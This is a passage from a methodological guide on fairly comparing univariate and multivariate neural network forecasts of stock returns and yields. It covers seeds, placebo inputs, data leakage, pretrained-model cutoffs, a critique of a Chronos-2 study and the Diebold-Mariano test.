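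Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, compared nine types of network on 12 currencies, cryptocurrencies and stock indices, giving each type five tuning trials per asset class and forecast horizon. Saidd then froze the settings for 648 final runs. Saidd points out that many earlier comparisons tuned the new network carefully and left its competitors on default settings. Five trials is still very few, and they could easily miss a network's best learning rate.

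Both networks should also use the same stopping rule, such as stopping after ten passes through the training data (epochs) without a lower validation error and keeping the weights from the best epoch. Training both for a fixed number of epochs is not equivalent, because one network may still be improving when the other has begun to overfit.

Moretti and colleagues recommend changing one design choice at a time and rerunning every competing model instead of copying its published score. Extensions of older networks often change several things at once. For example, *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (Döbelt, 2026) starts with an LSTM that uses only the returns of S&P 500 stocks, then adds economic series, industry labels and stronger safeguards against overfitting. Attributing a gain to the economic series would require a run that adds only those series.

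In *Stock Prediction Based on LSTM*, Li, Liao and colleagues forecast the closing prices of two Chinese stocks and concluded that multivariate forecasts are better. On one stock, the mean absolute error was 0.080 yuan for the univariate network and 0.025 yuan for the multivariate one. But the univariate network used a learning rate of 0.001, while the multivariate one used 0.006 according to the text, or 0.0006 according to a table. For the other stock, the look-back windows differed as well.

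The lower error is also hard to believe. On the 13 days of prices printed in the paper, using the previous close as the forecast would have missed by 0.23 yuan on average. The added inputs included the daily percentage change, so the network may have received the change it was meant to forecast.

### Matching the size of the network

Extra inputs bring extra weights. An LSTM layer with $h$ units and $k$ inputs per day has

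$$4h(h + k + 1)$$

weights. With 64 units, that is 16,896 for the stock's own return and 17,152 with an index added, a difference of 1.5% that hardly matters. With 20 other stocks it is 22,016, or 30% more. Any change in the error could then come from the larger network instead of from the stocks.

The gap can be far wider in other designs. *Design and Analysis of Robust Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Prediction* (Sen and Mehtab, 2021) forecasts one Indian stock with convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the window of days. The univariate network had 769 weights and the multivariate one had 7,373, mostly because it also had more layers.

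An analyst could shrink the LSTM with 20 other stocks to 55 units, which brings it back to about 16,900 weights. But it would then have less memory for the stock's own history, which is another difference between the two networks. I would rather run the univariate network at two sizes, 64 units and 73 units, the larger having about 21,900 weights. If the network with the other stocks beats both, its size is probably not the reason.

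The closest match is a univariate network with the same number of extra columns, filled with a placebo series that carries no information about the target. Columns of zeros would match the number of weights but not the ability to overfit, because weights that multiply zero never affect the forecast.

Moretti and colleagues tested a layer in the same way. They replaced the attention across series in a network called iTransformer with a plain layer. The squared error barely changed on three datasets (0.149 against 0.148 for electricity use, for example) and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on solar power. A good score for the complete network would therefore have been poor evidence that combining the series helped.

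### How many seeds to run

The seed fixes a network's starting weights, the order of its training examples and any random dropout. A comparison based on a single seed can be misleading, as Guo's results for attention across stocks showed.

Sitaula and Opitz ran each design 30 times, and the standard deviation of the RMSE across runs was 0.51 to 1.40 index points. The gain in the running example would lower an RMSE of 54 points by only 0.07. Even with the smallest standard deviation, 0.51, the analyst would need more than 450 runs per arm for a difference of 0.07 to reach two standard errors. Their networks forecast price levels. Networks that forecast returns under a strong penalty should vary less, but three runs will rarely be enough.

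Saidd concludes that three seeds are enough, because seeds accounted for at most 0.04% of the variation in error. But that figure is relative to the differences between nine kinds of network, including the LSTM, which did very badly. It does not show that three seeds are enough when the expected difference is a fraction of a percent.

*A Compact Selective State-Space Model for Cross-Sectional Stock Return Ranking* (2026) also uses three seeds, but describes inference from so few runs as coarse. Its network had a significantly higher Rank IC than every competitor, but the steadiness of its IC did not differ significantly from that of an LSTM or two other networks. With three paired runs, a difference has to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 2.3 for ten runs.

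Ten seeds per arm is a reasonable minimum, and twenty is better. If the difference between the arms is still smaller than two or three standard errors, the analyst should add runs to both arms or call the result undecided. A report should give the number of runs, the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and preferably every score, not just the best one.

Averaging the forecasts of several runs removes much of this noise. If the forecasts of different seeds vary around their common average with variance $s^2$, the expected squared errors are

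$$\text{MSE}_{\text{one run}} = \text{MSE}_{\infty} + s^2, \qquad \text{MSE}_{n\text{ runs averaged}} = \text{MSE}_{\infty} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $\text{MSE}_{\infty}$ is the error of an average over endlessly many runs. Extra inputs often raise $s^2$, so a series can look harmful in single runs and useful once the analyst averages 20 of them. It is worth reporting both scores, with the same number of runs in each arm.

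However, all the seeds are tested on the same days. A small spread between them rules out chance in training as the source of the gain, but the gain could still be due to chance in the test period.

### Placebo series

A placebo arm has the same design as the real one, but with an uninformative series in place of the index. The two networks have the same shape, so the same seed gives them the same starting weights, and the analyst can compare them pair by pair. The table lists three placebos and the explanation that a clear win for the real series over each would rule out.

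| Added series | What it keeps | What it lacks | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Average and standard deviation | Everything else | The extra weights alone helped |
| The index, shifted by several years | Extreme days, calm and turbulent spells | Any link to the stock's dates | Any realistic market series would help |
| Randomly chosen stocks | Market-wide moves on the right dates | The special link to the target | Any other stock would do as well |

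Random noise is the easiest placebo to beat, especially when the real series moves slowly. *Conditioning on a Volatility Proxy Compresses the Apparent Timescale* (2026) studies whether the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, helps explain how strongly stocks move together. For placebos, it models the VIX's dependence on its last nine values and simulates 100 artificial series with the same persistence, mean and variance. An analyst who adds interest rates or a volatility index should use similar placebos, because a network can infer the approximate date from a slow-moving series.

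A shifted history can serve as a placebo without any simulation. With seven years of training and test data, the analyst can replace each day's index return with the one from seven years earlier. An analyst who adds several series should shift them all by the same amount to preserve the relations among them. The weakness of this placebo is that the real index, unlike the shifted one, is volatile when the stock is. The real index could therefore improve the forecasts more than the placebo does just by carrying information about current volatility, even if it doesn't lead the stock.

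Randomly chosen stocks from the same dates share the same market turbulence. If adding the target's largest customer as an input gives better forecasts than adding these stocks, the business link probably matters. If the random stocks work just as well, the network is using market-wide movements, and an index would be a simpler input.

The random choices should resemble the real one. *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026), which tests signals from financial social media, creates placebos by randomly reassigning whole signal histories among 429 stocks. One version allows any swap, and another only swaps between companies of similar size, so that size alone can't explain the result. The paper makes 10,000 random draws for each version.

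*Public Trader Identity* (2026) uses 200 draws to test whether the trades of certain people help to forecast returns. It picks traders whose orders tend to be costly for those on the other side, then compares them with random groups of equally active traders. For returns one second ahead, the chosen group raised R² by 1.44 percentage points, and the best random group by 0.88. At thirty seconds the real gain was 0.11 points, within the random groups' range of up to 0.14. The formula for the p-value is

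$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of placebo gains at least as large as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of draws}}$$

With 200 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. Neural networks take longer to train, but 19 draws are enough for p to reach 0.05. Each draw should contain as many series as the real group. In *Public Trader Identity*, the random groups were somewhat smaller than the real group, so the paper treats its ranking as descriptive.

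If the analyst found the real series by searching 500 candidates, comparing it with a single random stock is too easy a test. The analyst has to choose the placebo by the same search, for instance by shifting all 500 histories in time and again picking the one with the strongest correlation in the training data.

### Crossing added series with pooling

Many papers compare a univariate network trained on one stock with a multivariate network trained on hundreds, which changes both the inputs and the training data. To separate the two effects, an analyst can train four networks, one for each combination of inputs (the stock's own history, with or without the index) and training data (one stock or many pooled together). The analyst must score all four on the same stocks and days.

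The numbers below are invented. They are out-of-sample R² values, measured against the no-change forecast and averaged over 100 stocks and 20 seeds. The table adds two placebo rows to the basic design.

| Inputs | One network per stock | One pooled network |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | −0.60% | +0.05% |
| Own history and shifted index | −0.85% | +0.03% |
| Own history and a random stock | −0.80% | +0.08% |
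| Own history and index | −0.70% | +0.15% |

Suppose the standard error of a difference between two rows, computed across seeds, is 0.03 points in the single-stock column and 0.01 in the pooled column.

Pooling raised R² by 0.65 points, and adding the index to the pooled model raised it by another 0.10. With single-stock training, adding the index lowered R² by 0.10. Comparing only the top left cell with the bottom right one would wrongly attribute the whole 0.75-point gain to multivariate input.

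The placebo rows show why the sign changes. The real index beats the shifted one by 0.15 points in single-stock training and by 0.12 in pooled training, so it carries about the same information in both. But an uninformative extra input worsens the forecast by 0.25 points when the network learns from one stock, and by only 0.02 when it learns from 100. A random stock does 0.05 points better than the shifted index in both kinds of training, presumably because it moves partly with the market.

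The index should be added to the pooled network but not to the single-stock ones. Someone with data on only one stock should use the no-change forecast, which beats the single-stock network with or without the index. These results apply to this test period, and the standard errors, which are based on seeds, don't measure how results vary between years.

### Two studies of the NIFTY 50

Uncontrolled comparisons can be badly misleading. In 2020, one Indian research group published two papers on forecasting the NIFTY 50, an index of large Indian companies, a week at a time, and the papers reached opposite conclusions.

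*Stock Price Prediction Using Machine Learning and LSTM-Based Deep Learning Models* (Mehtab, Sen and Dutta, 2020) forecasts the index's opening level. Its two most similar LSTMs had the same general design and a two-week window. One received past opening levels, and the other also received the high, low, close and trading volume. The RMSE was 3.7% of the average index level with one variable and 17.1% with five. The paper concludes that multivariate analysis "is not a good idea" for such networks.

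They ran each network ten times, which was good practice for the time. The univariate network's RMSE ranged from 390 to 449 points and the multivariate network's from 1,163 to 2,799. (The paper reports a standard deviation of 1,237 for the multivariate runs, but the ten listed values give about 628.) The averages differ by more than seven standard errors, so an unlucky seed does not explain the gap, but a fault shared by all the runs still could.

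Failed training is by far the most likely explanation. The multivariate network received all the univariate network's inputs, so it could have matched that network's accuracy by giving the extra inputs no weight. Yet its RMSE was 1,801 points, or 16%, for Monday, the first day of each forecast. By the earlier formula for linear models, adding 40 useless inputs (four variables over ten days) with about 1,000 training days would raise the squared error by about 4%, but here it rose about 21-fold.

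The scale of the inputs may have caused this. Mehtab and colleagues define rescaled variables but describe this network's inputs as the five original ones, so raw trading volume could have outweighed the prices.

Too little training is another possible explanation. In their 2021 follow-up on a single company, Century Textiles, Sen and Mehtab trained a very similar pair of LSTMs, the univariate one for 70 epochs and the multivariate one for only 20. The two networks were almost the same size, with 502,601 and 505,801 weights. The univariate network's error was 0.84% of the average price and the multivariate network's was 1.03%, a gap of about two standard errors over ten runs. So using five variables does not normally make such a network much less accurate, and even this small gap may come from the shorter training.

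In the other 2020 paper, *Stock Price Prediction Using Convolutional Neural Networks on a Multivariate Timeseries*, Mehtab and Sen (2020) favour multivariate input. They forecast the daily percentage change in the index's close. According to the text, the RMSE fell from about 0.9 with one variable to 0.4 with four. But the paper's table gives 0.93 for the multivariate network on test data, slightly worse than the univariate 0.90. A third version, with a separate sub-network for each variable, scored 1.09.

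Even if 0.4 is right, the two networks differed in more than their inputs. The univariate network had one convolutional layer and trained for 20 epochs in batches of 4 examples. The multivariate one had three convolutional layers and trained for 70 epochs in batches of 16. There is also reason to doubt the univariate errors, because the error for each weekday was the same with one week of input as with two, which is very unlikely for two separately trained networks.

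Neither paper tests whether other stocks help, because the extra variables were the index's own daily prices and, in the LSTM study, its volume. Neither compares its networks with the no-change forecast, so it isn't clear that any of the networks was worth using.

### A recent test on individual stocks

Studies of individual stocks that use all of these controls are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* comes fairly close. It tests a "concatenated" design alongside its single-stock and pooled networks, using the same 50 mid-sized US companies, the same test years and ten seeds per design. According to the paper's formula, the concatenated design is one network that takes 300 inputs, covering all 50 stocks at once, and forecasts all 50 returns.

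| Training | Squared error (×10⁻⁴), 2022 | Squared error (×10⁻⁴), 2023 | Rank IC, 2022 | Rank IC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per stock | 4.726 | 3.037 | 0.0001 | −0.0050 |
| Concatenated | 4.739 | 3.113 | −0.0081 | −0.0020 |
| Pooled | 4.633 | 2.926 | 0.0030 | 0.0195 |

The concatenated network's squared error was 0.3% higher than that of the separate networks in 2022 and 2.5% higher in 2023, as one would expect with hundreds of extra inputs. The paper says this design was worst on every metric, but its Rank IC in 2023 was slightly better than that of the separate networks.

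The paper describes the design in two incompatible ways. Its discussion attributes the poor results to breaks where the series were joined end to end, which would mean the network received one long series instead of 300 parallel inputs. If so, the experiment did not test the use of other stocks as inputs.

Every design included the S&P 500's return among its six inputs, so no network used only a company's own history either. The paper reports averages over the ten seeds but not their spread, and includes no placebo. Nor does it test a pooled network that also receives other companies' returns, the combination that would be most useful to most analysts.

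## Keeping future information out

Matched networks, repeated seeds and placebo series don't prevent leakage, the use of information that would not have been available when the forecast was made. An index that reflects news from after the forecast can beat every placebo in every seed. A univariate forecast can leak too, but it uses only one series from one exchange. Each auxiliary series has its own closing time, holidays, publication delay and revisions, and the analyst often chooses it knowing how it later performed.

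Even a small leak can look like a real gain. Suppose the two banks from earlier have a same-day correlation of 0.8 and neither leads the other. If a data file records bank A's return one day too early on a fraction $p$ of days, A's recorded return will have a correlation of about $0.8p$ with B's return on the next day. A mistake on one day in 16 produces a correlation of 0.05, the same as the true lead in the running example.

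Filling gaps in the data can let future information into the inputs. If a stock's exchange is closed on Monday and the software copies Tuesday's price into the empty row, Monday's input contains Tuesday's price move. The analyst should fill gaps only with earlier values and check a few holidays by eye.

### When each number became available

Every number has two dates, the day it describes and the time it first became available. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, uses this distinction to build a formal method for checking forecasting programs. A simpler approach is to store both dates and let each forecast use only values that were already available when it was made.

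US government bond yields show why the second date matters. The U.S. Treasury calculates each day's yields from price quotes at about 3:30 p.m., half an hour before the New York stock market closes. The Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) publishes them at 4:15 p.m. on the next business day. Monday's yield therefore reaches users of that release on Tuesday, 15 minutes after the stock market closes, although a trader with live quotes knows it on Monday afternoon. A test can use either source, as long as the analyst would have used it at the time.

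An analyst can check for misdated closing prices by looking at days with big news. The Federal Reserve announces its interest-rate decisions at 2 p.m. in New York, after the Indian exchange has closed. After a surprise decision, the S&P 500 should move on the same date and Indian shares on the next. If the file shows both reactions on one date, one of the series is probably misdated.

Economic data also pose problems because they are released late and can be revised. The monthly 10-year yield in ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* is an average over the month's business days. Databases usually date monthly averages on the first of the month, so if a daily model uses July's value on 2 July, its input includes information about the next four weeks. Statistical agencies also revise figures such as employment and economic output, sometimes years later,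 and most databases show only the latest version.

ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of economic data by release date, lets the analyst rerun a test with the figures as first published, each entered on the day it came out. If a gain in forecast accuracy disappears, it came from using figures before their release or from using revised values. Where no archive exists, the analyst can delay the series by its usual publication lag. This corrects the timing, but the test still uses revised values.

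### Future values passed as known

Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) built Chronos-2 to accept future values of inputs that are known in advance, such as holidays. But a historical test file also contains the future returns of every other stock, and one wrong setting can pass them to the model.

In the AutoGluon library, the user lists the columns that are known in advance, and the software treats all others as past-only. AutoGluon's *Forecasting with Chronos-2* demonstrates this by forecasting a building's electricity use for the next day from that day's weather. Air temperature alone reduced the error by about 32%. If an analyst wrongly listed a competitor's share price as known in advance, the error would probably fall a lot too, and the software would give no warning.

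The Darts library takes past and future covariates as separate arguments. Dai, Bader and Gysi (2026), in *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, write that its automatic date alignment prevents leakage. Alignment protects against pairing the wrong rows, but it can't detect that the user has labelled a share price as known in advance, or that a date in the file is wrong.

A direct check is to run the forecast twice with the same random seed. Before the second run, the analyst replaces everything after the forecast date, in every series, with nonsense values. The second run repeats the whole program, including data preparation. If the forecast changes at all, future information has reached it.

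This kind of test can miss leaks that the chosen dates and altered values don't trigger. Fonseca planted 33 leaks in deliberately difficult programs, and a two-run test missed 18 of them. Another common test, which cuts the data into pieces in several ways and compares the results, missed all 33. Fonseca's own checker, which analyses the program without running it, found every leak but also rejected some clean programs. The miss rate in ordinary research code may well be lower, but passing the test doesn't prove that a program is free of leaks. Repeating the test on many dates, especially around holidays and data releases, makes it stronger.

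### Hindsight in choosing and preparing series

An analyst who studies today's largest technology companies from 2000 onwards has chosen them using knowledge of their later success. Their prices share a strong upward trend, so a model that extends the trend of the whole group will look skilful. In 2000, an analyst would probably have picked Cisco and Intel instead. The analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the input companies again at each forecast date, using a rule such as "the largest companies in the industry on that day", and including companies that later failed or merged.

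Pooling stocks can leak future information even when each stock's own data are split correctly. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that one series' training period may include dates that are in the future for another. Suppose a network trains on some companies up to 2024 and forecasts a different company in 2020. The training data include the market crash of March 2020, which hit nearly every share. The same calendar date must therefore separate training from testing for every stock.

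They also warn against smoothing, decomposing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it. A centered five-day average for Wednesday includes Thursday's and Friday's prices, and if the test targets are smoothed too, the forecasts are scored against smoothed prices instead of actual ones. The two-run check detects this leak if the program does the smoothing but misses it if the analyst smoothed the file beforehand, so the altered values have to go into the raw data before any smoothing.

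### How much each leak is worth

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured the effects of several leaks by breaking one rule at a time. They used 439 US stocks and 186 Chinese ones, and tested each year from 2016 to 2024 separately. In the clean version, a model ranked the stocks after the close, using only data available by then. The strategy held the top tenth in equal amounts, buying at the next morning's opening prices. The data, model settings, test dates and trading costs were the same in every version.

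Their main measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. They compute it from daily returns after costs and multiply by √252 to annualize it, without first subtracting the interest rate on cash as the usual definition does. The table shows results for models that forecast five-day returns. The first row gives the Sharpe ratio in the clean test, and the other rows give changes from it. "Ridge" is ridge regression, and the graph network links stocks with correlated returns.

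| Rule broken | Ridge, US | Ridge, China | Graph network, US | Transformer, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Rolling features centered | +19.43 | +21.70 | +18.83 | +9.19 |
| Full day's data, purchase at that day's open | +21.65 | +26.16 | +21.06 | +6.09 |
| Scaling based on the full sample | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.38 |
| Graph based partly on future returns | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
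| Purchase at the same day's close | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.01 | +0.41 |

A Sharpe ratio of 20 means the average daily return is about 1.3 times the standard deviation of daily returns. If returns were normally distributed, such a strategy would lose money on only one day in ten. The clean ridge model would lose money on about 48% of days.

Centering leaked future information by moving each rolling statistic three days ahead. A 20-day average dated Monday ran up to Thursday, while the model was forecasting the return from Tuesday's open to the following Tuesday's, so the input included data from about half of the forecast period. The other large leak came from choosing stocks using a day's high, low, close and volume, then assuming they were bought at that morning's open. Even a rule that bought the stocks with the highest 20-day return gained 5.41 from this leak in the US, because the day's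 rise counted in both the ranking and the profit.

In the US, the LSTM gained less from the same two leaks, 4.67 and 4.26. Zhang and colleagues trained it for a single pass over at most 12,000 examples, so it probably learned less of everything, including the leak. Its smaller gains therefore don't show that LSTMs are less vulnerable to leaks.

Full-sample scaling changed little because it gives the model only two constants per feature, a mean and a standard deviation. The features were mostly returns and rolling statistics, whose means and standard deviations barely depend on the test years. The result doesn't cover the common practice of scaling price levels so that the lowest price in the whole file is 0 and the highest is 1. With that scaling, a share that never rises above 0.4 in the training period must reach 1 later, and a pooled network could learn that such low values precede a rise.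 Either kind of scaling can be checked by computing the scale from the training period alone and seeing whether the result changes.

The future-informed graph was weak for a different reason. It used same-day correlations from about six months on either side of the month's first trading day. These correlations show which stocks will move together but not whether they will rise. A graph of leaders and followers, built from lagged correlations over the full sample, would be much more dangerous because it would select relations that held in the test period. As the earlier search among 500 useless candidates showed, such selection can turn a loss into an apparent gain. The analyst should rebuild any graph using only the data in each training window.

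Small leaks also deserve attention because they are harder to notice than the leaks behind the table's largest numbers. With a 20-day horizon, the future-informed graph raised the US graph network's Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.83, which a researcher could easily publish, whereas a ratio of 20 would look wrong at once. The increase may be chance, since the same change lowered the ratio in several other cases.

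Zhang and colleagues used a fixed list of stocks instead of reconstructing past index membership, so their clean ratios may be slightly too high. Both versions of each test use the same list, which should remove most of this effect from the differences between them.

### Pretrained models trained on later data

A pretrained model's weights can also contain future information. If the developers trained the model on data from after the forecast date, its weights partly reflect what happened next, even if every input ends before that date. The two-run check can't detect this because changing the input file doesn't change the weights. Excluding the target share's returns from the training data is not enough either, because the model may still have learned from later returns on the share's competitors or on the market.

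Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* that a model whose training data runs past the forecast date usually forecasts worse than one trained only on earlier data, although it might seem natural for it to do better. They used financial models from Rahimikia and colleagues, each trained on data up to the end of a different year. For a 2010 forecast, for example, they compared the model trained up to 2009 with those trained up to 2010, 2011 and 2012, giving all of them the same past returns as input.

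The targets were the returns of the US stock market and 13 others over one to twelve months. With models trained on US returns, the properly dated model had a lower squared error than the later ones in 18 of 20 US comparisons (five models at four horizons). Its median advantage was 5.94% of the error of a benchmark forecast, the average past return. In portfolios based on one-month forecasts, switching to the later models lowered the risk-adjusted yearly return by a median of 1.77 percentage points in the US.

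The weak results did not come from models that ignored the extra data. For one of the five, adding the first year after the forecast date changed the predicted direction of the market in 27.9% of months. If $f$ is the forecast from the properly dated model, $g$ the forecast from the later one and $y$ the actual return, the later model reduces the squared error by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)(g-f)] - \mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2]$$

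The first term is positive if the changes tend to correct the original errors. The second is the penalty for making any changes. In the US-trained models, the changes were large but corrected too little, perhaps because relations from later years suited earlier markets badly.

That explanation is not fully satisfying, because it is hard to see why one more year of data should do so much harm. Adding the last year before the forecast date lowered the average US error by 0.72% of the benchmark's error, while adding the next year raised it by 5.65%. The result also depends on the training data, since the later versions of models trained on global returns did slightly better at the median for the US market. These are small models that forecast whole markets, so larger models, or ones trained on the same stock they are tested on, could behave differently.

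Chen and colleagues stress that a forecast from a model trained on later data still breaks the rule, even when it is less accurate. It is safe to use a model with a documented training cutoff before the test period, or to test only on data from after the model's release. For Chronos-2, released in October 2025, the second option gives about 280 trading days by early December 2026. The standard error of a correlation over that period is 0.06, larger than the 0.05 in the running example, so the test keeps out future information but can detect only large effects.

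### The Chronos-2 test on stocks and Treasury yields

Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026) ran the most direct recent test of one series against many in *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*. They used Chronos-2, without further training, on each series alone and on groups of related series. One group was seven large US technology-related stocks: Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Netflix, Nvidia and Tesla. The other was US Treasury yields at ten maturities, from three months to 30 years.

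They made new forecasts every month on data from 2000 to 2025, for the next 21 and 63 trading days, using six months to three years of past data. Both arms used the same model, presumably with the same weights, which removes many of the problems with comparing separately trained networks. Joint forecasts had lower average errors for all 17 series. For the stocks, the average percentage error fell from 8.4% to 7.1%. For the 10-year yield, the RMSE fell from 0.218 to 0.034 percentage points.

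The paper gives no error for the no-change forecast, which copies the last value, so readers can't tell whether any of these forecasts beat it. For the 10-year yield, official data allow a rough comparison. The table lists the yield in six short periods. The data for five of them come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

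| Period | 10-year yield on successive trading days, % | Average one-day move, points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 Jan 2013 | 1.89, 1.87, 1.86, 1.86 | 0.01 | FRED |
| 30 May–5 Jun 2014 | 2.48, 2.54, 2.60, 2.61, 2.59 | 0.04 | FRED |
| 2–6 Mar 2020 | 1.10, 1.02, 1.02, 0.92, 0.74 | 0.09 | FRED |
| 10–16 Dec 2024 | 4.22, 4.26, 4.32, 4.40, 4.39 | 0.05 | FRED |
| 24–30 Dec 2025 | 4.15, 4.14, 4.12, 4.14 | 0.02 | FRED |
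| 29 Jul–4 Aug 2026 | 4.67, 4.68, 4.75, 4.70, 4.63 | 0.05 | Federal Reserve |

The root mean square of these 22 one-day moves is 0.06 points. Six periods are a small sample, but *Volatility Modeling of U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yields Using GARCH*, an online analysis of the full series from 1990 to 2025, reports a similar standard deviation of daily changes, 0.069 points. So the joint forecasts, made one to three months ahead, had a typical error of about half the usual one-day move.

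If daily changes are independent, using the last yield as the forecast gives a typical error of 0.069 × √21, or 0.32 percentage points, after 21 days and 0.55 after 63. Averaged over every day of the forecast period, the errors are about 0.23 and 0.39. With a univariate error of 0.218, Chronos-2 seems to have done about as well as this simple method, or somewhat better. The joint forecasts had a squared error about 97.5% lower than the univariate ones. A 10-year bond loses roughly 8% of its price when its yield rises by one percentage point, so the joint forecasts would have given its price months ahead to within about 0.3%, which is far more accurate than any genuine forecast of a heavily traded bond.

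The errors at different maturities suggest where the accuracy came from.

| Maturity | RMSE, yield alone | RMSE, all ten yields | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.123 | 0.062 | 75% |
| 1 year | 0.142 | 0.045 | 90% |
| 5 years | 0.223 | 0.036 | 97% |
| 10 years | 0.218 | 0.034 | 98% |
| 30 years | 0.201 | 0.044 | 95% |

The joint errors are smallest for the middle maturities and larger at both ends. Filling in a missing yield from the other yields on the same day would produce this pattern, because a 10-year yield has neighbours on both sides, while a three-month or 30-year yield has neighbours on only one side. The Treasury reads all the maturities off one fitted curve, so neighbouring yields are nearly interchangeable. In all four daily changes in the last row of the previous table, the 7-year and 10-year yields moved by exactly the same amount.

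Past yields don't help in the same way, because most of the error in a forecast of the 10-year yield comes from the whole curve moving up or down, and the other nine yields on the forecast date don't reveal that future move. The other yields' future values therefore probably reached the model, perhaps as covariates known in advance. A mistake in scoring the joint forecasts could also have produced the low errors.

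The stock results are less extreme but suggest the same thing. If all errors shrank in proportion, lowering the percentage error from 8.44% to 7.06% would cut squared error by about 30%, since (7.06/8.44)² is 0.70. If the univariate forecasts were as good as copying the last price, the joint ones would then have an out-of-sample R² of about 30%. By comparison, one of the properly dated models in Chen and colleagues had a squared error 3.45% below the benchmark's for the US market one month ahead, and they treat that as strong evidence of predictive value.

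For the other six stocks to truly lead the target by this much, their past moves would need a correlation of about 0.55 (the square root of 0.30) with the target's next move. A correlation of 0.55 would be ordinary between the moves of large technology stocks over the same period. Future values in the inputs would therefore explain why the gains were very large for yields, which move almost together, and moderate for stocks.

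Another possible explanation for the stock results is that the univariate forecasts were much worse than copying the last price. The joint forecasts could then be 30% better than the univariate ones and still have no value. For a share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2% and no pattern, copying would give an average percentage error of about 6.8% over the two horizons. That is close to the joint forecasts' 7.1%, but the seven stocks differ widely in volatility, so only a no-change forecast for the same stocks and dates could show whether this explanation is right.

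Das and colleagues discuss only leakage through the model's training data. They are certain that this data contained nothing from after 2023, and they point out that the developers did not explicitly include these series in it. They add that a model that had memorized the series would forecast about equally well with and without the companions, but they found a large difference. Such a model should also forecast better before 2023 than after, but the forecasts of yields were more accurate after 2023, and those of stocks showed no clear difference.

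These are reasonable arguments against memorization, although the two periods also differed in volatility and the level of interest rates. They don't rule out companions' future values in the input. Those values would improve only the joint forecasts, creating the large difference that Das and colleagues take as a sign of safety, and would help as much after 2023 as before.

Gaps in the data are another possible source of leakage. The 30-year yield has no official values from February 2002 to February 2006, and the paper doesn't explain how that period was handled. Interpolating across the gap would have put the 2006 yield into earlier inputs. But such leakage can't explain the main result, because the joint error for the 10-year yield was just as low (0.033) in a second set of tests on data from July 2010 onwards.

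Those later tests also include a mixed panel of all 17 series. Adding the stocks to the ten yields raised the RMSE slightly for eight maturities, lowered it from 0.0378 to 0.0374 for the 3-year yield, and left it at 0.0341 for the 5-year yield. Adding the yields to the stocks raised Apple's percentage error from 5.00% to 5.19% and lowered Alphabet's from 4.11% to 3.99%. Das and colleagues conclude that unrelated series add noise. That may be true, but if future values were in the input, the mixed panel would show only that stocks add little information about a yield once the model has the other yields for the same day.

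The leak is an inference from the low published errors, their pattern across maturities and the missing benchmark. The paper doesn't specify whether the companions' future values were blank, but the code is public, and the line that passes the companions to Chronos-2 should show whether they were. If that line is unclear, it would be enough to rerun a few months with the companions' values after each forecast date replaced by nonsense. The forecasts would stay the same if there were no leak. The error for the first forecast day is another check. For the 10-year yield, it should be close to 0.07 points, about twice the error that the paper reports for the whole period.

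## Measuring the gain and testing it

The Chronos-2 study left out the no-change forecast. An analyst can avoid this omission by first comparing each network with the no-change forecast, then comparing the multivariate network with the univariate one, and only then testing whether the difference between the two networks could be due to chance.

### Two comparisons before the test

Suppose a univariate network has an out-of-sample R² of −3%, and adding an index raises it to −1%. Both networks do worse than forecasting a return of zero every day. The squared error is about 2% lower with the index, but the index may not have supplied any useful information. When forecasts are mostly noise, shrinking them toward zero lowers their squared error, and an extra input can shrink them just by making training stop earlier.

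Comparison with a no-change forecast also shows when a network has learned very little. Elliot and Hsu (2017), in *Time Series Prediction*, forecast the S&P 500 with LSTMs. On raw prices, their best network missed by 21.4 index points on average, about twice as much as the no-change forecast (10.5). On percentage changes, a small network had an average error of 0.5847%, against 0.5861% for the no-change forecast. They describe this network as moderately worse than no change, although its error in their table is 0.2% lower. Without a statistical test, there is no way to tell whether a difference this small is due to chance.

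### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual test for a difference in accuracy between two forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It is a t-test on the daily differences between the two forecasts' errors.

The running example shows why such a test is necessary. The stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, and the univariate forecast is close to zero. On a day when the index return is one standard deviation above average, the multivariate forecast is a 0.1% rise in the stock. If the stock then rises by 2%, using the multivariate forecast lowers the squared error from 4 to 3.61. If the stock falls by 2%, using that forecast raises the squared error from 4 to 4.41. The daily differences are around 0.4 in either direction, while the average gain is only 0.01.

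With 1,250 test days, the calculation goes as follows.

1. For each day, subtract the multivariate network's squared error from the univariate network's: $d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$. A positive value means that the multivariate forecast was closer. (Some papers subtract the other way round, so check the sign.)

2. Average the differences. In the running example, $\bar d$ is 0.01.

3. Estimate the standard error of that average. For one-day forecasts, it is the standard deviation of $d_t$ divided by the square root of the number of days, or 0.4/√1250 = 0.0113.

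4. Divide the average by its standard error, which gives 0.88.

5. Correct for the length of the sample and look up the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two forecasts are equally accurate. Here it is 0.38, so the test finds no significant difference, although the index really does help.

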